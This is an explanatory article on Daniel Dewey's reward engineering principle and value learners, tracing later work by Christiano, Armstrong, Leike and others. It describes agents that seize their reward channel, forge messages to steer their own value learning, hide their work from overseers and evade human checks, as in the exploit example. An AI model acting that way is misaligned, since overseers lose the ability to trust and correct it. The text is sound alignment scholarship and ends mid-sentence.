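# Daniel Dewey's "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle" (2014)

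## Dewey's 2011 value learner and the case against maximising reward

In a short symposium paper in March 2014, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey argued that as systems that learn from reward become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that make them behave as wanted becomes both more important and more difficult. He called this the reward engineering principle. He had gone further three years earlier in *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), a paper for that year's conference on Artificial General Intelligence. There he argued that a very intelligent system should not have reward as its goal at all, and proposed a different kind of agent instead.

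### Reward, return and utility

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by giving it numerical rewards, so that it learns to act in ways that earn more. The system is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of actions and observations. The return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted. For example, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

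A utility function also assigns numbers, but to whole histories or outcomes, according to how good each one is. Reward reaches the agent from outside through some physical channel, such as a button or a program, whereas the agent applies a utility function itself when it compares plans.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the same 2011 conference, gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to turn in circles. Reward tampering, which older texts call wireheading, is reward hacking that changes the process that computes or delivers the reward. The robot's circling is not tampering, because it leaves that process intact. As an example of tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite 1954 experiments in which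 rats could bypass their reward process by pressing a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. The rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

### Why Dewey rejected reward as a goal

Dewey built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power. Suppose the agent acts for $m$ steps. Write $h$ for a complete history of all $m$ steps, $h_{<k}$ for what has happened before step $k$, and $a_k$ for the action at step $k$. In slightly simplified notation, the reward maximiser follows this rule:

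$$a_k=\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,\big(r_k(h)+\dots+r_m(h)\big)$$

The symbol $\arg\max_a$ picks the action $a$ that makes the rest of the line largest. The sum runs over all complete histories. $P(h\mid h_{<k},a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to history $h$, given the past and the choice of $a$ now. The terms $r_k(h)$ to $r_m(h)$ are the rewards in $h$ from step $k$ to the end.

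The rule doesn't refer to what people want. People can only arrange the environment so that reward depends on their goals, for example by pressing a button whenever the agent has cleaned a room. The agent then cleans because that is the best way it has found to get the button pressed. But the link between clean rooms and button presses is part of the environment, which the agent's actions can change. If the agent takes control of the button and keeps people from taking it back, it gets the same rewards without having to clean and without the risk that somebody withholds them. An agent that can find and carry out such a plan scores it above cleaning. A weaker agent never finds the plan, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger agent would behave.

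Dewey concluded that careful design cannot fix this. A better sensor or a guarded button only changes how the agent gets rewards without serving human goals. A penalty for touching the button also fails, because it reaches the agent through the same channel as the rewards, and an agent that controls the channel can block it.

Ring and Orseau made a similar argument about agents with a "delusion box", a device that can replace any incoming observation with one the agent chooses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reward maximiser sets the box to report a reward of 1 for ever once its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.5 without the box does this by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

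Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, restated the case against maximising reward as a problem of evidence. People send a large reward to mark some state of the world as satisfactory. The agent may instead conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

The argument applies to an agent that follows the rule exactly and looks far enough ahead. A system trained with reward may have picked up habits that earned reward in the past without ever planning to get reward. Everitt and colleagues think that design can do more than Dewey allowed. Their agents can judge future plans by their current reward function, which removes the incentive to rewrite it. They list Dewey's 2011 paper among the sources of that idea. False inputs to an intact reward function need a separate remedy.

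### From a fixed utility function to a learned one

Dewey's second agent, the observation-utility maximiser, has a utility function $U$ in place of the rewards:

$$a_k=\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,U(h)$$

The designers fix a function $U$, which assigns a number $U(h)$ to each complete history $h$. When the second agent considers a plan to rewrite $U$, it scores the resulting future with the current $U$, and a future in which its successor pursues something else usually scores badly. The agents would still differ if $U$ were called a "reward", because the first agent predicts the reward it will receive and can therefore forge it, while the second computes $U$ itself.

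An agent that maximises Dewey's $U$ can still forge its observations. Ring and Orseau found that a goal-seeking agent whose utility depends only on observations also uses the delusion box, once faking success takes fewer steps than achieving it. Dewey's $U$ depends on actions as well, so a designer could in principle give low utility to every history in which the agent covers its own camera. But someone has to think of those histories and assign their utilities, and do the same for everything else people care about. The formula can reproduce any agent (let $U$ be 1 when every action is the one that agent would take, and 0 otherwise), so its generality doesn't help the designer choose $U$.

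The third agent, the value learner, starts out uncertain about which utility function is right:

$$a_k=\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_{U\in\mathcal U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is a pool of candidate utility functions, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one given everything that happens in $h$. The inner sum is the average utility that the candidates assign to $h$, weighted by those probabilities. The agent uses the first probability in the rule to predict what will happen and the second to treat what happened as evidence about value. Dewey wrote that an agent of this form can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function.

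The weights depend on the complete history, including the part that has not yet happened when the agent chooses. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why, using the example of a drone that delivers sandwiches. It also points out that the inner sum depends only on $h$, so it amounts to a single utility function. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser whose designers specified its utility function indirectly.

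### An illustration: the delivery drone

In an invented example, a drone must deliver to a user who is equally likely to be at home or at work. It succeeds 90% of the time at the home address and 50% at the workplace. Its pool holds two utility functions. $U_{\text{home}}$ is 1 for a successful delivery to the home and 0 otherwise, and $U_{\text{work}}$ does the same for the workplace. Before take-off, the drone can read an accurate message from the user's phone.

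Reading the message and going where it points scores $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$, while flying home without reading it scores $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, so the value learner reads the message. A drone that scored every plan with its present half-and-half weights would fly straight home, because every delivery would count for half, and reading and obeying the message would score 0.35 instead of 0.45.

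Now suppose the drone can make the message read "home" wherever the user is, and its learning rule treats the message as true, so that $P(U_{\text{home}}\mid h)=1$ whenever $h$ contains the word "home". Forging the message and flying home then scores 0.9, which beats honest delivery, but the user is at home only half the time and so gets a sandwich only 45% of the time. If the rule accounts for the tampering, a forged message is no evidence of where the user is, and the weights stay at one half each. The forged plan then scores 0.45, so the drone no longer gains by forging.

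The main objection to value learners is that they may steer what they learn in this way. The three action rules do not determine whether that happens. In the drone's case, it depends entirely on $P(U\mid h)$.

### How to stop an agent steering its own lessons

Armstrong (2015) named the objection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. In the paper's example, an agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, and may first ask which value is right. If it judges its later actions by its current values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The drone that flies straight home makes the same mistake. If the agent instead judges those actions by the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth 2, so it asks.

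A harder version of the problem remains after this fix. Suppose the agent already foresees that the answer will be "cake". It avoids asking, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves its values split and lets it cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Armstrong proposed to rule this out with a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. The honest drone meets this condition, since reading the message moves the probability of "home" to 1 or 0 with equal chance, which keeps the average at 0.5. Forging the message breaks the condition because it moves the average to 1.

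That condition turned out to be too weak. An agent that expects to hear "the moral option is the hard one" still gains by not listening, although cake and death remain equally likely on average. Armstrong therefore required the balance to hold conditional on every fact, but conceded that it was unclear how to build such an agent and that the requirement might be too strong to be useful. As a fallback, he proposed an agent that is compensated in utility for every authorised change of values, so that it neither resists nor seeks the change. An odd drawback is that such an agent will give up anything it may value later for a little of what it values now.

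Armstrong also faulted Dewey's formula for failing to distinguish worlds that look the same to the agent. Dewey's weights depend on the history the agent sees, while Armstrong's depend on the world, which may contain facts the agent never observes.

The danger is clearest when the reward signal is the evidence about value. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a value learner which assumes that signal is accurate scores every action exactly as a reward maximiser would. In their chess example, the agent assigns twice the probability to losing being bad (utility −1) as to losing being good (utility 1). It still loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, which it treats as proof that losing was good. Their remedy allows only actions for which the agent's predicted rewards match the rewards it would expect from its beliefs about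 utility. Under that restriction, losing is worth −1/3, and the agent prefers a neutral position worth 0.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues gave the fullest treatment in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can shift the reward function it expects to learn, and uninfluenceable if the agent only learns facts about the environment that determine the right reward function. The learning process of the drone whose rule allows for forgery is uninfluenceable, because the user's location determines the right reward function and the message is only evidence of that location.

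Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks recommends. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. If it loses 1 point for asking the mother, it still asks her, because it then gets 9 in total instead of 1. Yet under either reward function alone, asking her is the worse choice. They proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of certain loss.

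Some problems also remain here when the average is kept fixed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent may swap which side's victory will earn it reward. Swapping leaves the probability of each reward function at one half, but the agent still swaps because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Under the proposed counterfactual repair, the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned had it followed some fixed default policy, so its actual actions can't change the target. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, with "go to the mother" as the default and the mother's answer as the standard of correctness. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1.

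| Answers the agent expects | What the ordinary learner does | Score it gives itself | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

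The counterfactual learner does better by the mother's standard every time, but the designers had to choose that standard beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the process against steering therefore limits people's freedom to correct a mistake later, and that freedom was much of the attraction of learning values.

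### What the 2011 paper left open

No computer could run the value learner as written, because it sums over every possible future, and approximations create problems of their own. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead has reason to alter its future self to look one step less far, then two, so that the later self keeps to the original horizon. Averaging over candidate utility functions also requires a common scale, since multiplying one function's values by ten leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged but gives it ten times the weight in the decision.

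The larger gap is that Dewey did not say where the pool of utility functions or their probabilities come from. If the pool leaves out the function people actually hold, no amount of evidence will add it. Everitt and Hutter, who counted the 2011 proposal among those that were "speculative or vague", listed $P(U\mid\text{observation})$ as what a value learner's designer must supply. One candidate source is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function from what people do, but they warned that its straightforward versions also reward an agent for tampering with the evidence. Later reward models, which learn to predict human judgements, address part of this gap.

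Instead of specifying what is good, the designer of a value learner has to specify what counts as evidence of it, including how each kind of interference affects that evidence. If the drone's designer overlooks one way of forging the message, the learning rule counts the forgery as real evidence, and the plan that scores 0.9 is available again.

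## The 2014 paper and its argument

Three years after proposing the value learner, Dewey returned to ordinary systems trained by reward. *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) was one of ten papers at *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held at Stanford on 24–26 March 2014.

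The reward engineering principle is that reward design becomes more important and more difficult as RL systems become more general and autonomous. It applies to the whole reward mechanism, which includes the sensors, programs and people that produce the rewards, as well as any formula.

### Two trends and two effects

Generality is the range of tasks and situations in which a system can act effectively. Autonomy is the degree to which it acts without people directing or checking its steps. A system can have much of one and little of the other. A heating controller may run for years without supervision but do only one thing, while a chatbot may answer questions on any subject but have a person read every answer before anyone uses it. The principle therefore makes four claims, and some are better supported than others.

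The paper's easiest claim to defend is that autonomy makes reward design more important. If a person approves each step, they can reject the bad suggestions that a bad reward produces. Without that person, the system acts on them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, likewise held that as autonomous systems spread, it becomes increasingly important that they behave as intended.

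A training flaw can do more harm in a more general system, because people use the system for more things and the flaw can affect all of them. In his May 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey made the related point that very powerful planning systems, used many times, are likely to cause a catastrophe through accidental misuse. If each use carried an independent 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one in a hundred uses would be 63%.

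Dewey illustrates the claim that generality makes rewards harder to design with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The robot is rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up. If it can also empty its dirt container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The same reward would have worked for a robot that couldn't empty its own container. The textbook's remedy is to measure how clean the floor is, but that measure could fail for a robot able to cover the sensor.

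Autonomy makes the reward harder to design because it removes the supervisor who would make up for gaps in it. Someone watching the vacuum cleaner will stop it from emptying its container onto the carpet even if the designer never thought of that, but if nobody is watching, the designer has to foresee the problem.

Greater skill alone does not always have these effects. Chess programs went from playing weakly to playing far better than humans while the reward for winning stayed just as easy to define, because a program that can only make legal moves has no way to win except by playing chess. These effects are more likely when a system gains new kinds of action, or gets good at actions its designer had dismissed.

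### An illustration: an exploit that usually fails

In an invented example, an agent can follow the strategy its designer intended, which earns a reward of 8 and is worth 8 to the designer. It can also try an exploit, which earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful exploit is worth −20 to the designer, and a failed one is worth 0.

If the exploit succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p$. A reward maximiser therefore tries it only when $10p>8$, that is, when $p>0.8$.

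| Chance that the exploit succeeds | Expected reward from trying it | What the agent does | Expected value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | Intended strategy | 8 |
| 0.79 | 7.9 | Intended strategy | 8 |
| 0.81 | 8.1 | Exploit | −16.2 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | Exploit | −18 |

The reward is the same in every row. A designer who tests it on agents whose chance of succeeding at the exploit is 0.79 or less sees perfect behaviour, and then a slightly more capable agent does great harm. The change is this sudden only because the agent knows its odds and maximises expected reward exactly. A system that learns by trial and error might attempt the exploit early and fail, which would give the designer some warning.

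Suppose a person checks the agent's work and blocks a fraction $c$ of the exploits that would otherwise have succeeded. The chance of success falls to $p(1-c)$. For the agent in the last row, blocking one in five lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.72, so it goes back to the intended strategy. Blocking more than one in five would deter even an agent whose exploit never fails by itself. Fairly light checking can therefore make a flawed reward safe to use, and an engineer who then removes the checks to make the system more autonomous exposes the flaw. A more capable agent may also learn to evade the checks. If it evades half of those that would have caught it, $c$ falls to 0.1, the chance of success rises to 0.81, and the exploit becomes the better strategy again.

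The designer could instead raise the reward for the intended strategy to 11, so that this exploit would never be worth trying. But the designer would have to know that the exploit exists and how much reward it yields, and the weaker agents never tried it. A more general agent may also find a different exploit that yields 12.

### How the principle fits with the 2011 paper

In 2011 Dewey rejected reward as a goal for very capable agents. The 2014 principle treats reward design as an engineering job that gets harder as systems improve. The two positions are compatible because the 2011 argument is about agents that control their own reward channel, while the principle also covers the many systems with far less control. An agent that controls the channel can give itself the highest possible reward, so raising the reward for honest work achieves nothing.

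It is also a weaker claim, because reward design could become more difficult every year while engineers' methods improved even faster, and rewards would then fail less often.

### Does a better agent need less reward design?

Older research suggests that one part of reward design, compensating for an agent's limitations, should shrink as agents become more capable. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, start from the finding that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, its designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the resulting design problem the "optimal reward problem". The designer evaluates the agent's behaviour with an objective reward function and chooses which reward function to build into the agent. A well-chosen built-in function can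 partly make up for limited computing power.

A robot 20 steps from the exit of a corridor might receive a reward of 10 for leaving. If it looks only one step ahead, that reward gives it no guidance, so the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the exit. The robot now walks straight out and earns a total reward of 30. A robot that can plan 100 steps ahead would find the exit without the bonus. On this view, reward design compensates for an agent's weakness, and a strong enough agent can simply be given the designer's own objective as its reward.

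The optimal reward problem takes the objective reward function as given, while Dewey's principle also covers finding a function that expresses what the designer wants. The designer still has to find that function even with a better planner. A limited agent may never find a flaw in the objective.

The bonus that served as a remedy earlier can also cause a new problem if the designer leaves it in place. Suppose the run lasts 100 steps and steps away from the exit carry no penalty. The far-sighted robot then does best by pacing back and forth and leaving at the last moment. It takes 60 steps forwards and 40 back, and collects a reward of 70 instead of 30.

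Still, the objection narrows the principle's claim about difficulty, which holds best for tasks whose aims people can't fully write down. When the objective is easy to state and hard to cheat, as in chess, better agents make the designer's job easier.

### Would an intelligent machine take a bad goal literally?

Richard Loosemore's paper at the same symposium, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, disputes the idea that an intelligent machine would pursue a badly specified goal literally. It argues that a machine clever enough to outwit people should also be clever enough to see that its instructions contain a mistake. A later essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, criticizes frightening AI scenarios for relying on a machine controlled by reinforcement learning, though it accepts that future AIs might behave in ways people don't expect.

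But understanding what somebody meant is different from being motivated by it. People can know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction and still use contraceptives without feeling that they have made a mistake. A reward maximiser can use knowledge of people's intentions to better predict what they will do, but rewards alone determine which outcome it prefers. The agent with the exploit could understand that its designer would object, and use that understanding to get past the checks.

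Loosemore's objection is stronger against the assumption that future machines will be reward maximisers. Engineers might build a system that acts on its understanding of what people intended and so would not take a bad goal literally. The principle covers only systems based on reinforcement learning, so it could be true and matter little if the important systems worked differently. But if engineers use rewards to teach a system to act on that understanding, they still face the problem of reward engineering, because rewarding exploits would train the system to disregard what it understands.

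### From the principle to a research agenda

Dewey then helped turn this concern into a research programme. *Research Priorities* drew on contributions from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and an open letter based on it collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell and colleagues divided research on robust AI into four parts. Verification concerns whether a system meets its formal requirements, validity whether a system that meets them still behaves in unwanted ways, security deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control people's ability to correct a running system.

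Reward design is mainly a problem of validity. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Even when the proof is correct, the system can do harm, either because $\phi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ is not what people wanted. The vacuum cleaner fails in the second way. Russell and colleagues noted that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

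They listed validity among the short-term priorities, next to self-driving cars and automated trading, so the agenda treated mistaken objectives as a near-term problem as well as one for a future superintelligence. Control covered the cases in which validity fails, and they summed it up as an engineer's question: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

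## How later researchers used the idea of reward engineering

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the term "reward engineering" from Dewey and turned it into a research problem in two essays, both online by May 2016. In each, he wrote that he was following Dewey. In a January 2016 copy of the earlier essay, *Reward engineering*, the term links to the 2014 paper.

### Replacing a hard objective with a learned proxy

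Machine learning often replaces an objective that is hard to optimise with an easier proxy. Christiano's earlier essay discusses cases where a learning system supplies the proxy, so nobody has to write it down. In temporal difference learning, for example, a program learns to predict the distant future by predicting its own next prediction. A chess program can then correct its estimate of its chances after every move instead of waiting for the game to end. In generative adversarial models, one program learns to produce images that a second program will classify as real, while the second learns to tell generated images from real ones.

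Christiano wanted to do the same with human judgement. A person's careful verdict on a piece of work may be the right objective, but collecting millions of verdicts costs too much. He proposed training a program to predict the verdicts and using its predictions as rewards. Researchers now call such a program a reward model.

Christiano's *Reward engineering* has a narrower subject than Dewey's paper, which covers the whole reward mechanism. Christiano's piece is also more hopeful. He thought most searches for a clever trick would fail, but the few successes could be very valuable.

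### An agent that knows more about its own work than its judge does

In the second essay, from May 2016, Christiano described what he called the reward engineering problem. An agent A acts in an environment, producing a transcript of what happened. An evaluation process gives the transcript a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A towards higher rewards. The designers can consult an overseer H, who is smarter than A and makes good decisions, as often as they like. They have to find an evaluation process under which A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Christiano did not require the evaluation to be efficient, since other methods might later make a demanding one practical.

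The simplest approach is direct supervision, in which H looks at the transcript and estimates how good it is. This works if H knows everything relevant that A knows. Write $G$ for how good the transcript really is, and $I_A$ and $I_H$ for what A and H know. If $I_H$ includes all of $I_A$, and the two start from the same beliefs, then a standard result in probability gives:

$$E\big[\,E[G\mid I_H]\;\big|\;I_A\,\big]=E[G\mid I_A]$$

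The left side is the score A expects from H, and the right side is A's own estimate of how good the transcript is. Since they are equal, A cannot expect to gain by doing something it believes to be worse.

H may misjudge A's action because A always knows how it came up with the action, and H may not. In Christiano's example, an agent has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with some changes. The agent needs only one source image to do this, but H would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it is original. So even a much smarter H may miss the copy.

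Suppose, for illustration, that A earns 0.6 for an honest drawing and 0.9 for a disguised copy, unless H recognises the source and gives the copy 0. If H recognises one source in five, copying earns 0.72 on average, so A copies. Honest drawing earns more only if H recognises more than a third of the sources.

Christiano's main remedy is to let H see how A produced its work. This is easy if A visibly looked at a particular painting, but hard if A memorised the painting during training, because the source is then hidden among millions of numerical weights. The designers could also train A to explain its work, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and the images it trained on. But an honest explanation would cut A's reward for the copy from 0.72 to 0, so the two aims of training conflict. Christiano also hoped that a smart H, given a full explanation, could resist attempts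 to exploit its biases. A commenter on the essay doubted this because A could learn to exploit those biases through the explanation too.

Imitation learning avoids scoring. H does the task, and A learns to produce transcripts that look like H's, for example by trying to fool a program that tells the two apart. This fails when A is less skilled than H. In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99% of the time, while A's tower always falls if A works at that speed. A should stack slowly, but H never does, and H occasionally knocks the tower over, so a fast failure looks more like H's work than a slow success does. Copying is also harder to catch, because the program that tells the transcripts apart cannot inspect A's internal workings, which would reveal whose transcript it was judging.

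With inverse reinforcement learning, the designers train A on a reward function inferred from H's behaviour. But if H always builds a perfect tower quickly, its behaviour doesn't show whether a tall, shaky tower is better than a short, stable one. The designers could ask H, but then they would need a model of how H's answers relate to its goals. Christiano thought a more serious problem was that the inferred function, once it starts scoring A's transcripts, is just another direct supervisor and can miss the copied picture in the same way.

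All three approaches therefore face the problem that A knows things about its own work that others don't. In an opinion published under the essay, the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, calls this the strongest argument that any solution must include transparency. The newsletter favours direct supervision, but questions whether safe AI always requires reward engineering, since future systems might not be built by optimising a reward.

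The assumption that H is smarter than A also needs defending. Once an agent is smarter than people, no unaided person can serve as H. Christiano's wider plan, iterated amplification, was to build H from a person working with AI assistants from earlier rounds of training, so that H would be smarter than each new agent. The rest of the argument depends on such a team staying smarter than the agent, which is an open question.

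### Why more complex agents may find more exploits

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read research agenda from June 2016, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. They argued that an agent with more strategies available is more likely to have one that exploits its reward function, just as a longer program is more likely to contain a bug. They also pointed to agents' growing autonomy, which brings their view close to Dewey's principle.

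The paper cites both of Dewey's papers, but not for this forecast. It lists *Learning What to Value* among works on wireheading, and the 2014 paper both among theoretical studies of how to avoid wireheading and among work by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Amodei and colleagues also thank Dewey for discussions. The forecast was their judgement and was not based on measurements, and they noted that designers could often fix such problems in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm.

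"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mainly adds a list of causes of reward hacking. For example, a designer might notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a fair guide to cleaning only as long as nothing was trying to maximise it. Another cause is that a robot never sees the whole office, so a reward for seeing no mess also rewards it for closing its eyes. The paper argues that such cases have general causes and might have general remedies, rather than being just individual designers' mistakes.

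One proposed remedy is to make the reward function itself an agent that looks for cases the trained system scores highly but a person would not. Amodei and colleagues added that this agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checks, which is the same condition Christiano placed on H.

### Learning the reward from people

Two years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), mostly at DeepMind, made Christiano's simple proposal the centre of a research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The plan divides the problem between a reward model, which learns from the user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent, which learns by RL how to earn that model's rewards. Both learn at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model as the agent finds new behaviour.

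The plan assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption often holds. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Christiano's copied picture is a counterexample, because checking the picture is harder than producing it.

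Leike and colleagues proposed applying the method repeatedly to train agents for work that people cannot judge unaided, and described this as a form of iterated amplification. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, the user would first train helpers to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters. Each helper's job is simpler than writing a novel, and together they let the user judge one without reading every page. If the helpers all overlook some quality, the agent may sacrifice it. Nobody yet knew whether small errors in one round would grow in the next.

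The paper includes an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that shows how such a reward can fail. They trained a reward model for an Atari game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on its rewards. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. A better reward model would fix this in principle, but the paper acknowledges that whether this works in practice might be the plan's greatest weakness.

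Leike and colleagues were undecided about Dewey's claim that designing rewards gets harder as agents become more capable. A better agent is more likely to behave in surprising and unwanted ways, but it may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations. An agent that has already learned what fairness or cooperation is might also need much less feedback to understand what its user intends. They credit Dewey's 2011 paper with the first formal treatment of the alignment problem, but they do not cite the 2014 paper, though they share its concern.

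### "Reward engineering" as a way to speed up learning

Elsewhere in RL research, "reward engineering" usually means making rewards easier to learn from. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) surveys 55 papers in this tradition. It uses "reward engineering" for creating a reward function and "reward shaping" for adding extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns. The corridor robot's bonus for each step towards the exit was reward shaping in this sense.

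Careless shaping can create an exploit, as when that robot paced back and forth. A method called potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward $R$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ into

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the exit. A step towards the exit then earns 1 and a step away costs 1. The robot starts 20 steps from the exit, so every route out earns a bonus of exactly 20, and pacing gains nothing.

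Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the best strategy unchanged, but for the same reason it can't fix a bad objective. Dewey's vacuum cleaner would still earn the most reward by dumping its dirt, and shaping might only help it learn this sooner.

Ibrahim and colleagues nevertheless treat Dewey as a founder of their survey's subject. They credit his 2014 paper for their definitions of both terms, and include it despite their rule against purely theoretical work. In the introduction, they write that as agents become more sophisticated and autonomous, reward design becomes "a crucial, yet increasingly challenging aspect" of developing them. This is nearly the reward engineering principle, though the sentence has no citation. Most of the survey is about faster learning and better performance, with reward hacking as one pitfall among several.

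### Rewards from the world instead of from judges

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, wanted to rely less on human judges. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an agent whose rewards come from experts' opinions cannot discover strategies the experts fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action led to. For a cake recipe, for instance, the reward could come from a person who ate the cake and reported whether it tasted good, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

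This addresses a weakness of direct supervision, because the judge no longer has to be smarter than the agent. It also lets designers reward results that nobody yet knows how to achieve, such as a stronger material. To keep people in charge, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network over time, so that people could correct a bad reward before it did serious damage. They concede that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Their reference list contains neither of Dewey's papers.

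Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of RL agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a sufficiently capable agent with the fitness reward could force its user to exercise for ever, or take the step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. He also argues that the adjustable network doesn't help by choosing flexibly among reward functions if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour. He cites Dewey's *Learning What to Value* to support the view that such flaws were well known by 2011.

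The dispute is largely about whether people can keep correcting the reward. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, watching it and fixing the reward works well today, and he expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan around its programmers. An agent that judges plans by its current reward has a reason to hide anything that would lead people to change that reward. If it instead cares about the user's reported satisfaction, it has a reason to manipulate the reports. Silver and Sutton don't explain how to handle an agent that capable, but Byrnes's examples also assume an agent with great power over its user. His warning is about systems that get nearly all their behaviour from RL, and he thinks chatbots that learned mainly by imitating human text are a different case.

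In another essay from 2025, Byrnes called for a new field of "reward function design". He complained that a 300-page RL textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He warns that a penalty for bad behaviour only applies when somebody detects it, so in practice it punishes getting caught. He looks to the human brain for ideas, because its innate rewards lead to compassion and respect for norms in at least some people. He suspects this is partly because human social rewards respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what others can observe, which would explain why many people take little pleasure in praise they know they don't deserve. Nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works. Byrnes believes a safe reward function probably exists, but says neither he nor anyone else has found one.

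## Evidence on whether reward design gets harder as agents improve

If Dewey is right, a flawed reward that works with a weak agent should tend to fail with a stronger one, and a reward that keeps working should take more effort to design. Amodei and colleagues expected the same in 2016. Researchers have since tested the idea in simulators and on language models, and the results only partly support it.

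### When one reward can stand in for another

Designers often train an agent on a proxy reward because they can't measure the true reward, meaning what they actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

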